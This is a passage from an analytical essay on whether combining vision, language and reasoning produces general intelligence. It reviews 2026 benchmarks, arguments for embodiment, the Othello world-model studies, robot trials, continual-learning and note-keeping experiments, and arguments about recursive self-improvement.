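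Extending the trends is risky for the same reason. If the benefit of pictures for image-related text kept growing at the rate found in *More Than Seeing*, a thousandfold increase in compute would raise it from 8% to about 47%. The experiments cover only a 24-fold range, and the spatial advantage didn't grow steadily even within that range.

Tests of current systems are less controlled but more relevant to what those systems can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of an image that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

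The questions come in families of four, to test whether a model that solves one version can also solve close variants. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the five best averaged 86%, ranging from about 81% to 92%. Even occasional errors lower such a score quickly, because a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row, if its errors are independent. Yet in every family, each of the five found a right answer in at least one of four attempts, so they had the abilities but didn't always apply them.

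Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with these visual questions than with questions in text or symbols, as one would expect if the error happens before the reasoning starts. For example, a model that misjudges which mugs are steaming can still miscount them however long it reasons.

The models would probably score higher on a random sample of easy questions than they did on this exam. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts and the failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. They also tested the models without tools, and an agent that could enlarge the neon sign might do better.

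*HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests that the visual weakness extends beyond one exam. It contains 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories, including reading text, counting and following moving objects. Its developers checked that people could answer the questions and removed ambiguous ones, but still found consistent weaknesses in the models. They add that a wrong answer shows a gap in ability but not its cause.

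Neither benchmark tests how well the leading models combine their abilities. Kelly and colleagues limited each question to a single skill so that a failure would be easy to interpret. Better evidence comes from tasks such as operating a computer, where a model has to read the screen, understand an instruction and plan its next steps. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 72.6% of tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which would hardly be possible if it failed as often as Baichuan did when information came from two sources. The best systems of late 2026 therefore probably don't fail as severely as the models in *Compose and Fuse*, although milder versions of the same failures could explain some of the tasks Astra still gets wrong.

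The remaining errors in perception are mainly evidence against a different premise, that engineers can build each ability at human level. Vision is close to that level on a single try but is less consistent. Until it is as reliable as a person's, a leading model's mistakes may come from an ability that is still below human level, so it will be hard to tell whether combining human-level abilities would produce general intelligence.

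## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Some researchers think general intelligence requires embodiment, meaning a real or simulated body through which a system acts on its surroundings and senses the result. On this view, combining vision, language and reasoning isn't enough, because they don't include physical action.

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, made a detailed case for this in *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, which The Gradient published in June 2025. It has five premises:

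1. A general intelligence must be able to solve physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot.
2. Many physical problems can't be fully expressed in symbols.
3. Training a model to predict the next token teaches it rules about symbols, not a model of the world.
4. Dividing experience into modalities cuts connections that later joining doesn't restore.
5. Models copy the concepts people already have and don't learn to form their own.

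Spiegel concludes that researchers should start with a system that interacts with its environment, and let specialized ways of handling images or text develop from that. This conclusion depends on the further claim that a body would supply the missing abilities.

### Physical problems and the definition of AGI

The premise about physical problems depends partly on how AGI is defined. Spiegel thinks AGI must be general across all domains, including physical ones, while Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skill. A system that could do everything except untie a knot might be an AGI under their definition but not under Spiegel's, and no experiment could settle which definition is right.

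Repairing a car involves working out what is wrong and then doing the physical work. A mechanic who loses the use of both hands can still find the fault and direct an apprentice, and few people would say the injury had made the mechanic less intelligent. If AGI requires only the mechanic's understanding, researchers could test for it by having a system direct a person who does the physical work.

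In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) object to separating general intelligence from the body. They argue that anyone who dismisses movement as mere robotics could dismiss vision and language in the same way, until AGI meant only abstract planning. They add that planning also depends on the body, since a child-sized robot and a truck-sized one need different routes to the same place because the larger one may hit the ceiling or break the floor.

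They are right that a planner needs to know such things, but it can learn them without a body. A dispatcher who has never driven a truck can plan a truck's route from a list of bridge heights.

### What symbols leave out

Spiegel observes that two people can play the board game Othello entirely with pen and paper, but can't do housework such as sweeping a floor that way. Tan and Jaiswal make a related point, that language is an interpretation of reality. "A room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, but messiness is a matter of opinion and degree, and a description precise enough to avoid this ambiguity would be too long to use.

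This is a good argument against expecting a system to learn housework from words alone. It is weaker against symbols in general, because a symbol can also stand for a measurement, as Gato's 1,024 numbered steps did. If a robot's joint turns through 180 degrees, 1,024 equal steps would specify its angle to within a fifth of a degree. A human brain also has no direct contact with the objects around it, and works by sending signals to the muscles and receiving signals from the senses.

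### Othello and the dispute over world models

Othello is also the main test case for whether predicting the next token can teach a network about the world the tokens describe. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which discs are black and which are white.

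In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, in order, without the rules or a picture of the board. The next move it predicted was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. Another copy was trained on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorizing whole games can't explain the result.

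The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the state of each square from the numbers inside the model. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for an untrained model. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so they also altered those numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board.

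*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues, found that the model stores the board in a simpler form than this suggested. It represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is. The researchers could control the model's behaviour by adding and subtracting vectors.

Spiegel doubts that this amounts to a world model. He cites a later analysis that found the network had learned rules of thumb such as "if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list, then B4 is empty". That rule fails whenever a player fills B4 after A4. Spiegel thinks a network trained to predict tokens will learn a world model only if no easier method works.

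*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) provides evidence for both sides. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models' internal representations of the game were very similar. When trained on the full set of artificial games, every model produced an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If each move had an independent 0.1% chance of being illegal, the rate for two would be about 0.2%. Versions pretrained on ordinary text mostly did slightly worse than versions trained from scratch, so knowing a language was little help with the game.

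Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "world model", which *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes. In research on the insides of networks, the term means a representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, such as the position of the discs. In reinforcement learning, it means a model that predicts how the state will change. The Othello network has a good world model in the first sense, while Spiegel asks for one in the second. Both descriptions of the network could also be true, since a large enough collection of rules of thumb might reconstruct the board correctly almost every time.

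Spiegel's better argument is that the physical world differs from Othello. A list of moves determines the whole Othello board, but no amount of text determines where everything is in a kitchen. Video can supply some of what text leaves out.

Spiegel's claim that language models learn only syntax, the rules for arranging words, is less convincing. In his example, a model could reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" without knowing anything about size if it had learned a special rule for fridges and apples. But 10,000 nouns form about 100 million ordered pairs. Learning one approximate size for each noun would take only 10,000 numbers and would cover most of the same cases. If networks learn whatever is easiest, as Spiegel says, they should sometimes learn facts about the world because those are easier than the rules about words. A table of sizes is still far from the physics simulation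 he thinks many household tasks require.

### Separate modalities and new concepts

Spiegel argues that there is no single correct match between modalities. One photograph can have many good captions, and a robot can carry out one instruction with many movements. Training that pulls each picture and its caption towards the same vector therefore oversimplifies how they are related. Even when a model puts everything into one shared space, he says, it relies on separate decoders to fill in the details, so a concept may mean one thing in text and another in images.

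Some of the transfer experiments support Spiegel's objection. In one, a network could answer questions about yellow objects but couldn't draw them. But further training on mixed material can repair some of the damage. Spiegel suggests using one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. Gato was an early attempt at something similar, and Gemma 4 12B has no separate vision encoder. His objection therefore applies to a particular way of building multimodal models, and a model could avoid it without having a body.

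The premise about concepts has held up less well. Spiegel points out that people took hundreds of thousands of years to refine their concepts, while models learn only from the finished ones. But ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, which invented its own shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games, also turned their unfamiliar mechanics into working models and built its own tools. Games on a grid are a limited test, but Astra was evidently doing more than repeating concepts from its training data. Spiegel also requires concepts to be durable, and a model that loses its notes after the game doesn't meet that condition. Better memory would fix this, and it needn't involve a body.

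### Whether a robot would be more convincing

Tan and Jaiswal also claim that embodiment is the key to demonstrating AGI. Since there is no accepted test, they expect recognition to depend on a consensus among leading researchers. Superhuman chess, broad knowledge and high marks in law exams didn't produce that consensus. They think most careful researchers will be convinced only when an AI system has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in real-world situations that nobody has arranged for it. Young children know much less than a language model, but they cope with such situations without anyone having to restart or retrain them.

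A trial like this would be excellent evidence, because the real world is unpredictable and keeps changing while a system works out what to do. But that doesn't make a body necessary, just as finishing a marathon is excellent evidence of fitness even though many fit people can't run one because of bad knees. As a prediction about researchers, the claim is only partly right so far. Many were unconvinced by the September 2026 announcements, but Gary Marcus, for one, objected to the lack of evidence and definitions, not the lack of a robot.

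### What robots can do in late 2026

No published trial comes close to meeting Tan and Jaiswal's standard, but two results from November 2026 show how much robots have improved. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model wrote programs to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. The models practiced each of ten tasks five times and could save instructions for themselves. The scored attempts then took place in rooms with different layouts and lighting.

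GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It mastered four tasks: walking around packages in a warehouse, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If each task was attempted ten times and Astra always succeeded on those four, it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 attempts.

Its main weakness, like that of the other models, was grasping. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes. They got boxes onto a shelf only by squeezing them between the robot's palms. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models, including Astra, broke a dish after being told it was fragile.

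The result shows that a model trained mainly on text, images and software can direct an unfamiliar body after a little practice, though not that it could do so without the balance controller. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they move a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller.

As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, the software around the model greatly affects how well it performs. In an experiment by Robocurve, also described by Laurente-Ticong, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, with a median time of 4 minutes. The model hadn't changed, so a lack of physical understanding can't fully explain the earlier failures.

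Longer jobs are much harder. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a set of 16 simulated jobs in places such as cafés, warehouses and laboratories. When the models controlled free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra finished one. When they controlled a robot with a body and two arms, none of the nine models finished any. The jobs were the same, so much of that difference must come from the limits of the body. But even with floating grippers, the best model failed 11 jobs. It completed 46 of 80 short, separate tasks, and at that rate it would complete five in a row only about 6% of the time.

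The other November result involved real robots. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 worked on active production lines in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car required, with 96% success. Epoch AI notes that most industrial robots follow scripts or a human operator, so picking up loose parts autonomously is a real advance. But because this was a single task and the models had several weeks of additional training beforehand, the result is only weak evidence of general physical ability, though it is good evidence of a useful skill.

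Accuracy and versatility may conflict. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expected the last 4% to be difficult. If the 96% applies to individual parts, a robot that handled 500 a day would get about 20 wrong.

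Results for the previous version, released in July, varied widely between tasks. One humanoid succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It succeeded at a task with a dustpan 32% of the time. DeepMind reports that the new version's success rates are 30% to 100% higher, depending on the task, but even a doubling would raise the rate for the dustpan task to only 64%.

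Language models and specialized robot models also tend to fail at different things. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did very well at tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, where specialized models were better. A few more tasks requiring precise movement could have changed the ranking.

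This pattern suggests that understanding a physical task and carrying it out are separate abilities in machines, as they are in the injured mechanic. Researchers disagree about whether they will stay separate. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* quotes one researcher who thinks a single large model could eventually do both. Another points out that Astra pauses for seconds before each movement, which makes it too slow to react to sudden changes, and that it is too large to run on the robot itself.

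### People with missing senses or little movement

General intelligence does not appear to require a particular sense or a normally working body, because people born without one can still develop it. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on optics. Deaf children who learn a sign language from birth also develop normally. Those who grow up with almost no language are harmed by that lack of language rather than by their deafness.

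Losing both sight and hearing is a harder test. Helen Keller became deaf and blind at 19 months, learned words that her teacher spelled into her hand, and later graduated from college. Her case shows that touch can convey a whole language, but because she had seen and heard for a year and a half, it doesn't show that someone who had never done either could learn one the same way.

A robotics expert interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had assumed that robots would need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both by sight alone, after people had guided them through each task hundreds of times. One sense can replace another, but learning that way may take many more examples.

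Movement seems to matter less to human intelligence than the argument for embodiment implies. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan was born with severe cerebral palsy and couldn't speak, walk or use his hands. He typed with a stick attached to his forehead, published a book of poems at 15 and won the Whitbread Book of the Year for his autobiography. His life is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on skilled movement.

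Nolan could move his head and eyes, and his family responded to him and taught him, so his case isn't evidence that a mind can develop without interaction. A person who had never been able to sense or influence anything would have no way to learn a language, and nobody could find out what they understood. The human evidence therefore can't settle whether a mind could become generally intelligent just by observing.

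An experiment on animals suggests that some abilities require action. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw similar things. Only the kittens that had walked learned to reach out a paw towards an approaching surface and to avoid a steep drop. The others recovered within days once they could move freely. But these skills involve using sight to guide the body, and the experiment didn't test reasoning.

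Defenders of embodiment can reply that even a paralysed person inherits a brain that evolved to control a body. A neural network that starts from random weights lacks this inheritance, so it might need experience that a person can do without. Its training data may partly make up for this, since people with bodies wrote the text and filmed the videos. A system might therefore be able to learn this knowledge without a body, even if people needed bodies to produce it.

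Watching and reading can't fully replace interaction. Someone who only watches a barometer fall before storms can't tell whether pushing the needle down would bring rain, but someone who pushes it can find out. A model can read about other people's experiments, but it has to experiment for itself with a device that nobody has described. Definitions of AGI based on learning therefore require some interaction, although it needn't be physical. Tan and Jaiswal themselves include virtual environments in their definition of embodiment, provided that the agent senses and acts roughly as people do. Under a looser definition, a model that works out the rules of a game on a grid, or writes a program and reads the error message, would already count as embodied.

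## Memory and learning after training

A model can see, use language and reason well, yet be unable to keep what it learns. A new employee at an insurance company has to ask in her first month where the forms are and why some claims go to a second department. By her sixth month, she knows which repair shops overcharge, which manager wants the figures first and which mistakes she tends to make, and she has learned most of this by doing the job. An AI model may start with far more knowledge of insurance than she had, but without added memory it will retain nothing from six months of the same work.

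### Fixed weights and temporary context

Training changes a model's weights, but ordinary use doesn't. When someone asks a question, the program runs the input through the network and returns an answer, without measuring an error or adjusting anything. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user telling a model it did a good job, which doesn't change the weights.

Apart from its weights, a model can hold information only in its context window, the limited number of tokens it can take in at once. The window holds the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. A model can learn a lot within it. Given the rules of an invented card game, for example, it can play straight away. But the rules exist only in the input and in temporary numbers calculated from it. A new conversation starts with an empty window and unchanged weights, so the model no longer has the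 rules.

Developers keep the weights fixed for several reasons, including trust. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that users expect a model that worked yesterday to work today, and that a model that kept learning might behave differently for different people. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds that the test results, security reviews and outside approvals a released model accumulates apply to one exact set of weights. Changing the weights puts them all in doubt, which the paper describes as a bigger drawback than the computing required.

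Another reason is that new training damages old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. It has learned to output 2 for the inputs 1 and 1, with both weights equal to 1. Training it on a new example, in which the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3, raises the first weight to 3. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one.

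Weights of 3 and −1 would get both examples right, and training on the old example alongside the new one could produce them. Replay, one of three common remedies that IBM describes, reuses old examples in this way. The other two are limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills and adding new weights for new skills. In Google's Nested Learning, some parts of a network instead change quickly and others slowly. A prototype did better than a standard network on several language tests, but Goodhart says the results don't solve forgetting.

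### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. They argue that developers hide this weakness with "capability contortions", which use a system's strengths to make up for what it lacks. One is to put everything the system might need into a huge context window, as if the insurance employee reread every email since her first day before answering a question. They say that relying on a huge context window takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

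The other contortion is document search, in which the harness finds relevant passages and adds them to the input. This compensates for a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training. It also hides the fact that the model has no memory of its own experience. An employee can look up the rule on water damage in a filing cabinet, but she won't find what she learned from last month's mistake there unless somebody wrote it down.

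In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the opposite view, that a model's weights might never need to change. People often say that employees take six months or more to become productive, on balance, and a long enough context window could hold those six months of experience.

The length required isn't absurd. An employee who hears and reads an average of 50 words a minute takes in about 3 million words, or roughly 4 million tokens, in 1,000 hours of work. A million-token window would hold about the first six weeks, though images and video would fill it much faster.

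Patel doubts that longer context windows will be enough, because a model also has to use what is in them. For example, a complete record of six months at work could contain evidence that a repair shop overcharges, but the model would still have to notice the pattern. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that performance may suffer when a model handles longer contexts than it was trained on. Patel also thinks people learn by compressing their experience, which helps them apply it to new cases.

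Calling long contexts a contortion assumes that machines, like humans, need separate working and long-term memory. That separation might stop mattering if context windows became long, cheap and reliable enough. For now, the question is how well long contexts substitute for long-term memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory could be an added module that continually adjusts the model's weights. That would count against the strong version of the combination claim and support the weak one. But unlike a vision encoder, which passes its results to the language model without changing it, this module would keep changing the network that does the reasoning, so building and testing it separately wouldn't be enough.

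### Writing new knowledge into the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues mention a LoRA adapter as an example of such a module. It stores a change to a large table of weights as the product of two much smaller tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of width 16 needs about 131,000 numbers.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested something close to this on a model with 4 billion weights. They taught it 20 invented facts, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next. They then asked the model new questions about the first 19 facts, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

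The result depended heavily on the training examples. When the researchers trained the model on each fact as the same statement in two fixed formats, the final model answered 1% of the questions correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. With distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy that has the fact in its prompt, it answered between 13% and 31% correctly, depending on the method.

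In a further experiment, how much the model forgot depended on how the researchers taught it later facts. After ten more facts, the model answered 44% to 48% of the questions about an earlier one if the later facts came with varied examples, but only 8% to 9% if they came as repeated statements. How the researchers had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference, so the forgetting came mainly from the damage done by later lessons.

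Models also kept some knowledge of forgotten facts in their weights, even though they could no longer use it to answer questions. In the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. Even then, a typical model kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the statement itself.

For comparison, the original model answered 91% of the questions when the relevant fact was in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient. Twenty facts is also very few. The insurance employee probably learns that many in her first morning and still remembers most of them that afternoon. Bigger models might do better, but this is far from certain. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as language models grew.

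Some researchers are much more optimistic. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Laboratories may have unpublished methods, but the published measurements don't yet support this optimism. In October 2026, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* still judged that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

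### Learning from stored notes

Most developers keep the weights fixed and let the system keep notes. After a task, the model writes down a lesson, the harness saves it, and the model can search the saved lessons during later tasks.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated conversations with bank customers, each repeated four times. The basic agent could search about 700 policy documents but remembered nothing between attempts. With the model Mistral Large, adding notes based only on whether each attempt had succeeded raised the success rate to 1.6 times the basic agent's. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the basic agent's. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

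These gains are large, but the tasks were repeated, so a note from one attempt could contain the answer to the next. That is useful in a bank where customers have similar problems, but it is closer to remembering a case than to understanding the job. The researchers also work for a company that makes the memory system they tested.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, used related problems instead of repeated ones. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. A system that learns what the labels mean should need fewer searches as it goes on. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong. To separate learning from skill, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

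gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it gains 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. The best system's gain averaged 25.4% across six kinds of task, but it learned almost nothing on three of them. Systems often held on to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, was also one of the simplest. The same model gained only 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. With GPT-5.4, a dedicated memory system called Mem0 did about as well as the plain history, at 20.2% compared with 20.1%, while another called ACE reached 8.6% and cost more than three times as much. The maximum score is theoretical, so these figures don't show how far the systems are from human performance. Several newer models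 have also since replaced the ones tested.

Notes can even make a system perform worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a long series of grid puzzles and let them write, revise and delete their own notes. The table shows the percentage of puzzles the agents solved.

| Model | Without notes | Best result with notes | After 400 steps |
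|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Every model improved and then declined. By the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 still performed better than it would have without notes. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 repeatedly rewrote its notes on 33 puzzles it could already solve at least some of the time. Its average success rate fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds.

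Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the rewriting. Each revision can drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, or merge lessons from unrelated problems. An insurance employee might write "pay claims for burst pipes if the owner was at home", shorten it a month later to "pay claims for burst pipes", and then follow that. Keeping complete records of past attempts worked about as well as most of the methods that summarized them. But complete records keep growing, so a system that works for years will eventually have to summarize some of them.

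The decline may also be hard to notice. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that as agents accumulated stored material, their answers stayed well-formed but contained wrong values, even when the right information was still stored.

Better-organized notes can avoid some of these problems. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), agents extracted short lessons from their own work and combined them into guidelines, each listed with the number of lessons it came from. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more tasks with all 191 guidelines. The right amount of memory depended on the model, and strong models kept improving as the researchers added more.

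These experiments show that a system can get better at its work, at least for a while, without any change to its weights. They provide little evidence that the improvement continues as it does for a capable employee, and none of them followed an agent through six months of an ordinary job.

### Whether general intelligence requires lasting learning

Some sceptics go further than Hendrycks and colleagues. Like Chollet, they equate general intelligence with fast and efficient learning rather than a stock of fixed skills. They argue that having a skill includes being able to adapt it. A game-playing program with fixed weights might beat a professional in a five-game match, but over a hundred games in a month, the professional could find its weaknesses and the program couldn't adapt.

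In late 2025, one proponent of this view put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. A main argument was that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, which is no longer true. *AI #189* reports that within a year OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same period. The forecast itself remains open until 2032.

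The point about learning is stronger. A system can solve a famous problem in one long session and retain nothing from it, but that doesn't make it unintelligent. In 1953, surgeons treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed most of his hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores new memories. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests. Most people would say he still had general intelligence.

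Molaison had 27 years of learning behind him, much as a model has its training. His case suggests that an intelligent mind can keep reasoning after lasting learning stops, though it doesn't show that such a mind could have developed without it. He also could never have built up the knowledge of a job that an employee gains over six months. Whether a system needs lasting learning to count as AGI therefore depends on the definition, since a test of reasoning might not require it but most jobs do.

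### Crediting the model or the whole system

If a model improves only because its harness keeps notes, it isn't obvious what has become more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues, who compared a harness to a person's calculator, still give several reasons for testing the whole system. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the model alone also wouldn't show how the system performs in use. The human brain has specialized parts too, such as the hippocampus, but we treat memory as an ability of the whole person.

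Tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, its score no longer shows what it remembers. Giving the human participants the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

The harness clearly accounts for some of the performance. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model monitored an agent and reminded it of things it seemed to have lost track of. This raised the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, by 8.3 percentage points without any change to the agent.

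But how much a memory tool helps also depends on the model using it. *LiveMACE* (2026) gave five models the same memory tool for making decisions in changing markets. The tool's benefit to returns grew over time for DeepSeek and Grok, but not for the GPT model, which saved only one note.

An employer who wants to know whether an AI can do a job should test the whole system, because that is what the employer will use. In judging the claim that combining vision, language and reasoning produces artificial general intelligence, the notes and the software that manages them must be counted as additional parts, because a system that needs them has more than those three components.

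If the insurance employee lost her notebook in month six, she would still know most of her job, whereas an AI system with fixed weights that lost its notes would be back in month one. But a system's notes can be copied to another system, while her company can't copy six months of her experience into the next person it hires. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up on the same banking tasks, Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points without any practice of its own.

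## What self-improvement requires

The last premise of the combination claim is that a machine with human-level vision, language and reasoning can improve itself. This usually means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, which in turn make better ones. Copying one system's notes into another is less ambitious, because it spreads what the first has learned without producing a better kind of system.

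### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument implicitly requires each new machine to be able to repeat the process.

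Good's machine is by definition a better designer than any person. The combination claim starts with a machine that is only as good as people, so it also needs the premise that a human-level machine is good enough at AI research to design better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues use well-educated adults as their standard, and most of those adults couldn't improve a leading language model. A machine that matched the best expert in every field could, since AI research is one of those fields.

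Large numbers of machines might not make up for weaker research ability. The usual economic model of research treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, but only if the systems already match experts at AI research and cost no more to run than today's.

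A machine that can design a better one may still not start an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about how much more intelligence a machine gains by using what it has to make more. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines keep improving indefinitely, but the total improvement over the first machine approaches a limit of about 21%.

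### Four things called self-improvement

A system can improve by learning from experience, as the banking agents did when they saved lessons from their mistakes. This makes it better at its job, but knowing more about a bank's customers doesn't help it design a successor.

A model can also rewrite its own harness, for example by giving itself a better way to store notes or check its work. The gains can be large, as they were for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, although in that case people changed the harness. But if the model's weights stay fixed, it can't improve beyond what the best harness for those weights allows.

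A system that improves its training can get past that limit. It might write better practice problems, clean up the data or speed up the calculations, so that the next round of training produces a better model. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions an early case in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, though people still did most of the remaining work.

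The most demanding kind of self-improvement is carrying out all of AI research, from the idea to the trained and tested model. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "recursive AI" for a system that can do this without human input and produce markedly better systems. They define it separately from AGI.

People often use "recursive self-improvement" for several of these at once. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that the term would cover almost every technology if it meant any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Computer chips, for instance, run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in the number of researchers or computers. Fully automating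 research doesn't guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them.

### What automated AI research involves

A system that does all of AI research has to choose problems, implement its ideas, judge the results and obtain enough computing power. Its improvements also have to carry over to the next system.

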